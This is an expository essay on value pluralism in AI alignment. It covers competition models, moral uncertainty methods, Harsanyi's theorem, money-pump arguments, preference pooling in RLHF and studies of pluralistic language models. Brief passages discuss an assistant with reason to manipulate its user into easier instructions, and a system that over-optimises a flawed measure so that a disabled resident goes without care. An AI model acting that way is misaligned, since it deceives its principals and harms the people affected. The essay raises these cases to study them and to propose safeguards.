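Competition can harm basic needs even when everyone obeys the rules and no side wants the harm, as a model of contests introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock shows. Suppose followers of the achievement account settle in one community and followers of the fellowship account in another. Each community has 100 units of money a year and must spend 60 to meet its members' basic needs. Their leaders compete for seats on a regional culture board, and each community's share of the seats equals its share of total campaign spending. The leaders of either community value the full set of seats at 200 units, but the seats bring only prestige, which cannot pay for care.

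If the first community spends *x* and the second spends *y*, the first community's leaders gain:

200 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

Each community increases its spending until one more unit brings in seats worth one unit. By calculus, this happens when 200*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Because the communities are identical, *x* = *y* in equilibrium. The condition then becomes 200/(4*x*) = 1, so each community spends 50 units. Each gets half the seats and has 50 units left, 10 fewer than its members need.

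The table shows why neither side stops at 40, which would leave just enough for care.

| First community spends | Second community spends | First's share of seats | First leaders' net gain | First has left for needs (60 required) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 44% | 48.9 | 60 |
| 49.4 | 40 | 55% | 61.1 | 50.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 60 | 60 |

If only one side cuts its spending, its leaders lose slightly, as the second row shows. A promise by both sides to spend 40 is not enough, because either can gain by secretly spending about 49. A binding cap of 40 solves the problem because the shares stay equal, each side's leaders gain 60 instead of 50, and all the members have enough.

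The leaders in this model count the money they spend but not the harm to members who go without care. If they gave that harm enough weight, they would stop at 40 without a cap. In equilibrium each side spends a quarter of what the seats are worth, so needs would also be safe without a cap if the seats were worth 160 or less. A regional government could lower their value to that level by making the board less prominent, which may be easier than policing campaign spending.

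A cap also has to allow for differences in wealth. If one community had only 90 units, spending 40 would leave its members 10 short of what they need. Capping both communities' spending at 30 would protect everyone and keep the shares equal. Letting each community spend whatever remained after meeting its needs would also protect everyone, but the richer one would take 57% of the seats.

### What wins and what is good

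The cap succeeds because both sets of leaders want it. In a 2025 talk about the long-term future after advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this sort of problem, which rivals can solve by coordinating, from the harder problem that competition selects for whatever wins, which may not be good.

Carlsmith thinks agents with good values may well be unable to copy their rivals' strategies and then use the resources they gain for better purposes, as some people hope they can. He imagines "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Anyone who wants resources for something else loses by using them up to expand faster, but locusts lose nothing they care about and have no reason to agree to a limit. Good agents may have other handicaps, such as a refusal to lie or vulnerable people to protect.

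A small change to the contest reproduces his worry. Suppose one community's leaders care only about winning seats, so they spend all 100 units and leave nothing for their members' needs. If the other community protects its members and spends only 40, it gets 29% of the seats, so looking after people puts it at a disadvantage. The leaders can no longer fix this by agreement, because the reckless ones would oppose a cap of 40, which would cut their share from 71% to half.

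Carlsmith considers several reasons why a world of locusts might not be empty of value. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight rivals, and consciousness may come with any mind that can reflect on itself, though he treats this as an open question. Their world might also contain a changing variety of strategies, as an ecosystem does. For basic needs, the most important question is whether cooperation would survive in a form that helps the weak. Carlsmith is more doubtful about this, since strong agents have reason to cooperate mainly with those who can be useful to them.

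A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that competition can reward goodness, because businesses succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to what people want in proportion to their money. He accepts that the locust is a convenient example, chosen because nobody can bargain with it, and that real competitors might never include one. He is surprised by how confident others are that defenders will have the advantage in space, which would let careful societies keep what they hold. The recent success of liberal societies doesn't reassure him much either, since a century is a short record from which to judge every possible political strategy.

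He concludes that the best futures would probably require constraining competition a good deal, at least where locust-like values are concerned. He also finds this frightening, because whoever imposes the constraints could become a tyrant or halt learning and experiment. The danger seems smaller for a needs floor or a spending cap than for a ban on certain values, because a council can stop leaders from spending the care money without deciding which accounts of the good may exist.

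### Trade and threats

Rivals with different values can also bargain. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest case, one person cares about recycling and another cares about litter, and each agrees to do what the other wants. On a much larger scale, people who wanted a familiar kind of utopia could have the Milky Way, while those who wanted to maximize total well-being could have every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it hoped for.

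Such trades work best when people care about different things. Two people who both put worship first but worship different gods have little to offer each other, while either could make a good bargain with an environmentalist. Followers of the town's fellowship and contemplation accounts are also well suited to trade. The fellowship group could keep their festivals in the centre and leave the countryside quiet, a small sacrifice that would mean a great deal to the contemplation group.

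Trade alone does not protect people's basic needs, because what people get depends on what they can offer. A disabled resident may have nothing that the other groups want. The council should therefore secure everyone's care before the bargaining starts.

Threats could undo the benefits. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not, so she can extract resources from him by threatening to mistreat them. In the town, supporters of the institutes might threaten to vote down the care budget unless they got their building. The threat would work best on the people who cared most about the resident. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, spending even a small share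 of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. They are also unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last.

A care budget that no ordinary vote can cut would remove one target for threats. The institutes' supporters could still threaten to cancel the festivals, but losing a festival is not a serious harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse name two further obstacles to trade. If power is concentrated in a few hands, the best moral views may not be represented. A majority can also ban something that matters little to it but a lot to a minority, such as silent retreats.

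### Managing disagreement or moving towards an answer

Leibo and colleagues would not expect these bargains to end in agreement. They criticise the assumption that rational people would converge on a single ethics given enough time and information, and they treat lasting disagreement as normal. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch together pieces that stay different. They recommend AI systems that take account of their social context, adapt to feedback, and let each community shape its own norms within wider limits. Several overlapping authorities would share decisions about how those systems behave, so that no single patch could dominate the rest.

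This gives the fourth premise practical support, but a stable society doesn't necessarily meet everyone's needs. Leibo and colleagues accept that stability can come from coercion or inertia, with people merely acting as if they agreed. Their main aim is to prevent conflict from tearing society apart, and one disabled resident without enough care is unlikely to do that. The floor therefore has to be one of the shared rules that hold the town together, defended for its own sake. Defending it also requires the town to treat some questions as factual, such as whether four hours of help leaves someone unwashed. Leibo and colleagues are wary of the distinction between fact and opinion, so the council would need to rely on their concession that better information can settle some disputes.

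MacAskill is more hopeful about progress towards an answer. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses his word "viatopia" for a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when several huge problems arrive together. A society can sensibly aim for this stage first, as lost travellers can climb to higher ground before they know where to go. The stage might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to gain from trade and avoid wasteful competition such as the contest for seats. MacAskill also wants to keep many futures possible and to arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time.

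The two views disagree about whether there is a destination, but both oppose letting an early winner decide for everyone. Both also face the difficulty in the fourth premise. MacAskill wants the structures that keep options open to be hard to overturn, but structures that nobody can change would themselves close off options. A reasonable compromise is to make the protections for basic needs and the freedom to leave much harder to repeal than ordinary policy, and to leave the rest open to revision. His provisional list guarantees nothing to individuals. A minimum for each person would have to be added explicitly, since a town can be rich and well coordinated while one person in it lacks care.

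### What a low rank may affect

Suppose the council uses an AI system to rank the three accounts by how many residents endorse them, and contemplation comes last. The council might reasonably spend less on retreats, but it must not give a resident who holds the contemplation account fewer hours of care. A low rank, by any standard, must never reduce anyone's claim to have their needs met, because going without food or care harms people just as much when their view of the good life is unpopular, or even mistaken.

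A system that both ranked the accounts of the good and divided the care budget could cause this harm without anyone intending it, because it could learn to treat money spent on followers of a low-ranked account as badly spent. The council should therefore assess needs separately, and decide how much care each person receives without using the ranking or that person's account. It should also check for indirect clues to the account in the data it uses, such as membership of a meditation group. One test is to change only the account recorded in a resident's file and see whether their hours of care change. A resident's values may still affect the form of the care, so someone who prays at dawn can ask for a later visit.

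The ranking can also reduce the care people receive without changing their official entitlements. If followers of the contemplation account have been cooking for their older neighbours, and a low rank leads the younger followers to leave, the council will have to provide the meals. If first place brings a large grant or great prestige, leaders may spend their communities' care money on campaigns for a higher rank, as they did to win seats on the culture board. The council can reduce that temptation by keeping the rewards for first place small, and it should cap campaign spending if they stay large.

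## Arguments for one objective and for several

A council that keeps care separate from its ranking still has to choose a plan, and it may ask an AI system to choose one. Engineers usually give such systems a single-objective design, which maximises one number. A system with a plural design keeps several values or viewpoints distinct when it answers or decides. A value pluralist could use either design, because one number can combine several accounts of the good.

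### Building one number from several accounts

Formally, a single objective is a function *U* that assigns a number *U*(*a*) to every option *a*. The system picks the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number if outcomes are uncertain. For any two options, either one has the higher number or they tie, so the function ranks every pair.

The council can build such a function by multiplying each account's score for a plan by a weight and adding up the results:

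*U*(*a*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + *w*₃*v*₃(*a*)

One natural weight is the probability that the account is right. Suppose the council gives the achievement account 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The institutes plan then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 7, against 6 for the mixed plan, 5 for festivals and 3 for retreats. (This ignores the needs floor, which rules out both of the leading plans.)

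If the fellowship and contemplation accounts keep equal weights and the achievement account has weight *p*, the institutes plan scores 2.5 + 7.5*p*, while the mixed plan always scores 6. The institutes plan scores higher only when *p* is above 7/15, or about 0.47. A council that cannot tell whether its confidence in the achievement account is 0.4 or 0.5 therefore doesn't know which plan to choose.

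These probabilities add up to one only if exactly one account is right. A pluralist who thinks achievement and fellowship are both basic values would have to treat the weights as measures of importance and find some other way to set them.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 87% used a single objective, utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, but 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The researchers started from four influential papers on language models and human preferences and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Training on preferences usually means maximising a score, so we would expect utility maximisation to be common in this sample.

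Two researchers coded each paper, and they agreed only 54% of the time on whether it treated value as one thing, treated it as many, or left this unclear. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%.

Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who aligns a model by optimising preferences is committed to monism, among other beliefs. The town's weighted sum suggests otherwise, since a council could use it while believing that the three accounts describe distinct basic goods. The council would only have to accept that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. A paper's objective therefore doesn't reveal its theory of value, which may be one reason the coders disagreed so often.

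### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose there are two accounts and three possible outcomes, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the first account has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the outcomes' weighted totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never ranks first, whatever the weights. It does rank first if outcomes are ranked by their lowest score, because its lowest score is 4 and the others' is 0.

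Newberry and Ord (2021) argue in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that weighted sums tend to select extremes and reach compromises only under a narrow range of weights. If the compromise were (6, 6), for example, it would win only when *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6.

This limit applies to weighted sums, not to single objectives in general. A system could maximise the lowest score, which is also a single number, and would then select (4, 4). Adding the square roots of the scores would also select (4, 4), because 2 + 2 is more than √10 + 0, or about 3.2. Someone who wants a single objective therefore still needs a separate reason to add up the scores as they stand.

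### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied such a reason in 1955. His theorem concerns a group of people, but it applies equally to accounts of the good:

1. Each account ranks plans, and gambles between plans, by expected utility, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The combined ranking does the same.
3. If every account ranks one gamble above another, so does the combined ranking, and if every account ranks them equally, so does the combined ranking.
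4. All the rankings use the same probabilities.
5. Therefore the combined ranking is a weighted sum of the accounts' values.

The three outcomes above show how the premises exclude other rules. A fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an expected score of 5 on each account, so both accounts rank the toss above (4, 4), and the combined ranking must do the same. Under expected utility, the toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. A combined ranking that put (4, 4) above both outcomes would therefore have to put (4, 4) above the toss, which contradicts the unanimous ranking.

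*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the unanimity premise still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

The best reply is that agreement about results matters more than agreement about gambles. Both accounts have an expected score of 5 before the toss, but one of them scores 0 afterwards. Someone who thinks a shared budget should provide something for each side can reasonably choose the certain compromise. This reply is less convincing if the choice will recur. If the town chooses again every year, the two sides can take turns and average 5 each, which is better than 4. If it is choosing a building that will stand for a century, the losing side may never get a turn.

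The premise about shared probabilities also fails in many real disputes. Suppose the town could build a hall that would score (10, 0) if people mostly used it for classes and (0, 10) if they mostly used it for parties. Supporters of the achievement account think classes are 80% likely, and supporters of the fellowship account think the same of parties. Each side expects a score of 8, so both prefer the hall to an option that is certain to score (6, 6). But whatever the true probability, the two expected scores add up to 10, so they cannot both be above 6. The two sides agree only because at least one is wrong about how people will use the hall. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to AI systems with several aims, notes that the theorem fails when the rankings rely on different subjective probabilities.

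The theorem does not supply the weights, even when all its premises hold. The formal statement in *Measure of Morality* (2025) shows that utility has no natural zero or unit, so someone still has to decide how many points on one account of the good equal a point on another.

### The money-pump argument

An agent has incomplete preferences if it does not rank some of its options against each other. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that such preferences are irrational because a series of offers could lead the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

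Suppose the council's ranking has a gap between institutes and festivals, and that a small fee on either plan does not close it. It starts with the institutes plan and knows that a consultant will make these offers in order:

| Offer | If the council accepts | If the council declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Institutes, minus one fee | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Institutes, minus two fees | It gets offer 3 |
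| 3 | Festivals, with no fee | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Festivals, minus one fee | Institutes, with no fee |

The council reasons backwards from offer 4, where it might choose either plan. If it declined offer 3, it could end up with festivals minus a fee, and it could not get anything it prefers to festivals with no fee. It would therefore accept offer 3 and get festivals with no fee. At offer 2 it would then be choosing between that and institutes minus two fees, and it might choose either. If it declined offer 1, it could end up paying two fees, and it could not get anything it prefers to institutes minus one fee. So the council accepts offer 1 and pays a fee, although it could have kept the institutes plan without paying by declining every offer.

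Apart from some technical assumptions, the argument has four main premises:

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
2. A rational agent does not risk a worse result when it has no chance of a better one.
3. At each step, only the options still available matter.
4. If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

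The most promising reply is that options the agent has already passed up can matter too. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans, considers only those that are acceptable at the time, and then avoids any that was worse than another plan available earlier. At offer 4, the council would refuse to pay a fee for festivals, because it has just turned down festivals without a fee. Declining offer 3 is then safe, so the argument for accepting offer 1 fails. The council ends up with one plan or the other without paying a fee, and still ranks neither above the other.

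Gustafsson objects that an option the council can no longer choose is a sunk cost. But Petersen's rule only narrows down choices that the council's preferences leave open, and the objection would be good only if the rule made the council choose something it liked less. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) conclude from replies like Petersen's that rationality does not require complete preferences. *On money pumps* supports a more general version of their point by showing that behaviour can avoid exploitation without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions.

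A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule merely completes the ranking at the first step, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen's article already addresses this objection with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it ranks hay above water.

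Incomplete preferences have another drawback, however. It seems plausible that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that agents with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both this principle and Independence, the axiom that mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change which is better. The paper recommends giving up Independence. Defenders of expected utility may take the result as a reason to give up incomplete preferences instead.

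### Whether one number is easier to check

The practical case for a single objective is that people can tell when the system has failed:

1. People can test a system only if they have a way to identify wrong choices.
2. With one objective, a choice is wrong whenever another available option has a higher number.
3. With several objectives, the system's makers can defend almost any choice by pointing to an objective it served.
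4. Therefore a single objective is easier to test.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a list of comparisons is long and gives little guidance about new choices.

But such a test shows only whether the system maximised the number, not whether that was the right number to maximise. An auditor who saw that the institutes plan scored 7 and the mixed plan 6 would not learn that the institutes plan scores nothing for fellowship. Publishing all three scores would reveal this with little extra work. The test can also be impractical, because many utility functions are too complex for anyone to compute which option maximises them.

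Makers of plural designs cannot defend every choice once they have stated a rule for choosing. "Meet the needs floor, then choose the plan whose lowest score is highest" keeps the accounts separate, and anyone with the town's table can check that it selects the care-first plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar description of human decisions, in which people first judge the options by each value separately, then weigh the values against one another where they can, and finally decide. An AI system that worked in these stages could record each trade-off it made.

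### Comparing scales and limiting extreme theories

Philosophers call the method of weighting each moral theory by its probability *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. It treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather, and accounts for how much is at stake on each theory. But to use it, the council needs to know how a point on one theory compares with a point on another.

Doubling one account's scores can change a weighted sum, just as it can change the plans' simple totals. If the fellowship scores ran from 0 to 20, the mixed plan would beat institutes by 7.2 to 7. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) raises the same problem for AI systems that serve many people. It proposes using voting rules to combine each person's ranking of the system's possible policies, since a ranking does not depend on the scale of that person's scores. But rankings don't show how strongly people feel, and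 some of the rules are very hard to compute.

Another solution is to give every theory the same range of scores. The town's table already does this, since each account's best plan scores 10 and its worst scores 0. But the range depends on which options are being considered. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) illustrate this in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* with a grant-maker undecided between a theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

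| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker thinks the theories are equally likely and rescales each to run from 0 to 1. Without the rat experiment, eradicating the disease ranks first, with an average of 0.70 against 0.50 for cash. With the experiment included, cash ranks first, by 0.93 to 0.91, because rescaling to include this terrible option shrinks the differences between the other options on the all-species theory. The grant-maker can prevent this reversal by setting the range without options that are worse than another option on both theories, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest for a similar method.

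Without a common range, a theory with very high stakes can dominate the decision even if it is very unlikely. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing an insect, even unintentionally, is as bad as killing a person. Suppose the town council gives a 1% probability to a fourth account, on which the institutes' site is sacred and building there scores −1,000. This account alone would take 10 points off the institutes plan, which earned only 7 from the other three. A common range would prevent this, but a theory on which the choice is trivial would then have as much influence as one on which it is a catastrophe.

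### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop an alternative that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested. A person who is uncertain about morality imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, so a theory does not get more delegates when it assigns higher stakes to a choice. The delegates negotiate and vote as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups.

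In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% probability to a theory that only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that bans eating pork. The most likely single theory favours pork pie. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would choose lentil curry, because no delegates strongly object to it.

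The town's parliament may not choose the mixed plan. If the achievement account has 60% of the delegates and the others have 20% each, a lottery between their favourite plans gives an expected score of 7 for achievement, 3 for fellowship and 5 for contemplation. The mixed plan guarantees achievement only 6, so its delegates would probably reject it and win the vote for institutes. If the accounts had equal numbers of delegates, the lottery would give each an expected score of 5, and all three would do better under the mixed plan.

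Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead model the bargaining by measuring a plan's gain over a chosen starting point on each account, raising each gain to the power of that account's probability, and multiplying the results. If the starting point is zero on every account, the three specialised plans each have a product of zero, because each scores 0 on one account. The mixed plan's product is 6^0.6 × 6^0.2 × 6^0.2 = 6, and it beats the other three as long as every account has a nonzero probability. A weighted sum with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 selects institutes.

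This result depends on whether lotteries are allowed and, heavily, on the delegates' starting point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow lotteries between options, and a one-in-three chance of institutes with a two-in-three chance of the mixed plan does slightly better, with a product of about 6.2. No fact settles the starting point, because the delegates are imaginary and nothing happens if they fail to agree. If they started from the lottery between favourites, the mixed plan would leave the delegate for achievement worse off.

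Bargaining can also give different answers depending on whether a person considers the same choices separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to prevent human extinction or to help local homeless people. She is evenly divided between two moral theories. One puts most weight on preventing extinction and slightly favours killing the one person, while the other puts most weight on not killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Under the bargaining model, if she considers the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and give the money to prevent extinction, so that each choice follows the theory that puts more weight on it. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way if the theories treat the two choices as independent.

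Bargaining helps to explain why people split their donations between causes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it attractive for a morally uncertain donor to give each charity a share that matches the probability of the theories recommending it. But in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, splitting the money can be exactly as good as tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum, and they doubt that people who like to split would accept the toss. They tentatively favoured a version of expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 draft, but call the question open in the later version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

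### Whether reward is enough

AI researchers have had a similar dispute. David Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a reward is enough to produce every kind of intelligent behaviour. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022); a scalar reward is a single number. Eckersley had already argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use strict objective functions, because attempts to define one for a population conflict with strong moral intuitions.

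In the standard set-up, a system receives a reward *R* at each step, which depends on the current state *s* and action *a*, and it maximises the total:

*U* = *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*(*s*_T, *a*_T)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a reward cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise, because that value depends on something that happened earlier. Protecting the lowest score raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a town chooses (10, 0) one year and (0, 10) the next. Each account totals 10, more than the 8 it would get from (4, 4) twice. But if the reward is each year's lowest score, taking turns earns 0 and the repeated compromise earns 8. Engineers can solve both problems by including past promises and running totals in the state.

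A single numerical reward, however it is calculated, cannot leave two options unranked, because their rewards are either equal or one is higher. *Reward is enough* therefore makes a stronger case than its critics about what a system can learn to do, but a weaker one about what people value.

Gaps in what a system can compare may also make it safer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that earns a different reward depending on its instructions and adds up its rewards across all of them. This assistant would have a reason to manipulate its user into giving easier instructions. If it could not compare outcomes across sets of instructions, it would have no consistent reason to prefer one set to another. They admit that it is unclear how to build such gaps into a system at scale.

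### Disagreement hidden in pooled preferences

Even people who accept a single reward have to get it from somewhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The usual formula gives each option *a* one score, *r*(*a*), and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is:

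1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Suppose 60% of the town's raters hold the achievement account and 20% hold each of the others. They compare every pair of the original four plans equally often and always choose the plan that scores higher on their own account.

| Plan | Beats institutes | Beats festivals | Beats retreats | Beats mixed plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes | – | 80% | 60% | 60% | 200 |
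| Mixed plan | 40% | 80% | 80% | – | 200 |

When every pair appears equally often, plans with the same total get the same score, so the reward model would rate these two plans as equal even though every rater prefers one to the other. The result also depends on which other plans the raters compare. If the council adds the care-first plan, the mixed plan gets a higher score than institutes, because everyone prefers the mixed plan to the care-first plan but only 70% choose institutes over the care-first plan (assuming raters who see no difference pick at random).

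Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that this happens generally when the data omit whatever makes raters differ. The reward model in effect uses the points system that violates Arrow's independence condition. The three researchers proposed learning a range of possible scores for each option, so that a wide range would reveal disagreement. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead learns a separate reward model for each group of raters and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group scores lowest. This protects minorities, but it requires a way to compare scores between groups, and a group that dislikes every option could control the outcome.

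Such methods require information about the raters that researchers often don't report. In the survey by Smart and colleagues, 91% of the papers did not specify whose values they used, and only 29 of the 94 gave the number of raters. Some had replaced human raters with language models, which makes it even harder to discover where people disagree. In Li's example of hospital staff, nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis, and pooling their preferences can hide the difference.

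### Maximising a flawed measure

A measure that works well for comparing a few ordinary plans can become dangerous when a powerful system maximises it. Suppose a member of the town's staff has ten hours a week to divide between teaching and caring for the disabled resident, who needs five hours of care. If an AI system sets the timetable to maximise teaching hours, it will assign all ten to teaching and leave none for care.

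| Hours of teaching (measured) | Hours of care (not measured) | Resident's need met? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | No |
| 10 | 0 | No |

At first, more teaching does no harm, and the council might conclude that the measure is good. Beyond five hours, the score keeps rising while the resident goes without care. This happens because teaching and care use the same hours, the measure leaves out care, and the system searches thoroughly enough to find the extreme. If care had its own staff, or the system could change the timetable by only an hour or two, the same flawed measure would do much less harm.

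Adding a second measure does not necessarily help. If the system maximises hours of teaching plus *w* times hours of care, it will assign all ten hours to teaching when *w* is below 1 and all ten to care when *w* is above 1. Requiring at least five hours of care would solve this problem, as would giving each extra hour of either activity less value than the one before.

Several measures protect people better when the measures have different flaws, because a plan that exploits a flaw in one will tend to score badly on another. They offer little protection if they all omit the same thing. For example, a council's timetable could meet targets for teaching, hours of care and cost by scheduling the carer's visit for three in the morning. The council could add a measure of punctuality, but a system that searches hard enough may find a plan that exploits something else the measures omit.

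The council can also limit how hard the system searches, for example by having it choose among plans that people have already reviewed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another possible safeguard: keeping the system uncertain about what it should maximise, so that it has a reason to ask before doing something drastic. In the timetable example, it should ask the resident, who knows that a visit at three in the morning is useless even though every target has been met.

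## How plural AI designs have performed

Researchers have built and tested language models meant to keep several viewpoints distinct. Their results are hard to compare because a model can respond to disagreement in at least three ways, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

### Three aims for a plural system

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model has *Overton pluralism* if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) It has *steerable pluralism* if it faithfully follows a view that someone specifies, and *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population do.

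Suppose a resident of the town asks whether to take a well-paid job hundreds of miles from all her friends.

| Aim | How the model answers |
|---|---|
| Present the range of views | It explains why the achievement account may favour the job, why the fellowship account favours staying, and what the contemplation account would have her ask about either life |
| Follow a stated view | She has said that she holds the fellowship account, so it works out what that account implies for her |
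| Match a population | If 60% of residents would take the job, it recommends the job in 60% of conversations and staying in the other 40% |

The first aim is most directly relevant to accounts of flourishing because it lets the resident compare rival accounts before she decides. The second helps someone who already holds an account and wants to apply it.

The third design is useful for tasks such as trying out a survey, but it matches a population's answers without ranking them by merit. The 60% figure measures only how common an answer is. A resident who asks once will also get only one recommendation and may never learn that there was another. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model of this kind will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless its developers first exclude unreasonable answers.

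To do that, or to present a range of views, developers need a test of what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. This test is much looser than Rawls's, which requires a reasonable person to offer others fair terms. It could admit a popular plan to suppress a minority's way of life, and might exclude a view of the good life held by a few hermits. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add further restrictions, such as safety rules, which someone must also choose.

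Ordinary alignment training can make the third aim harder to reach. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers, using a distance where 0 is a perfect match. For a Gemma model and Japanese respondents, the distance was 0.33 before alignment training and 0.51 after. Nearly all the other models they tested also moved further from people's answers.

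### What researchers have tested so far

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) identified 70 relevant works available by 14 October 2026. Only 29 had both a clear aim and a defined group of people to check the results against. Some of the 29 had more than one aim or group, so they made up 38 entries in the survey's classification. Of these entries, 18 were for matching a population, 16 for following a stated view, and only 4 for presenting a range of views.

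None of those four studies checked the range of views separately for different countries or social groups. If a model listed the views that Americans on average consider reasonable, these studies could not show whether older people or a religious minority would consider the same views reasonable. The aim that matters most for rival accounts of flourishing therefore has the least evidence, although Wu and Bodhwani caution that their counts describe only the works their search found.

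The survey also explains how a model can get a perfect score yet fail completely. In its example, adapted here to the town, there are as many younger residents as older ones, and a model predicts how many in each group prefer festivals to retreats.

| Group | Actually prefer festivals | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Younger residents | 80% | 20% |
| Older residents | 20% | 80% |
| Whole town | 50% | 50% |

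The model reverses the results for the two halves of the town, but these errors cancel out, so its result for the whole town is exactly right. A council that checked only the last row might plan festivals for the wrong people.

A model with a small error can also omit a view entirely. Suppose 70% of a group hold the achievement account, 20% the fellowship account and 10% the contemplation account. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the group but omits the contemplation account. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting results by group and checking separately for missing answers.

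### Several small models around a large one

An early experiment, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), paired a main language model with six smaller ones, each trained on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. To present a range of views, the main model summarised all six models' comments on a question. To follow a stated view, it chose the comment that best fitted that view. To match a population's views, it answered separately using each comment and took a weighted average of the answers.

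The researchers compared this system with the main model alone, the same model told to reflect diverse values, and a version that consulted only the most suitable small model. They tested six main models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, and measured how many of the values listed in the Value Kaleidoscope data appeared in the answers. The full system improved on the best alternative by 28% with one of the two models they focused on and by 50% with the other.

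The advantage was smaller when the system had to follow a stated value. When asked whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could go either way, ChatGPT was right 60% of the time on its own, 66% with the instruction about diversity, and 73% with the six small models. On survey questions that had to be answered as a member of a particular group would answer them, the full system scored 56% and ChatGPT alone scored 53%.

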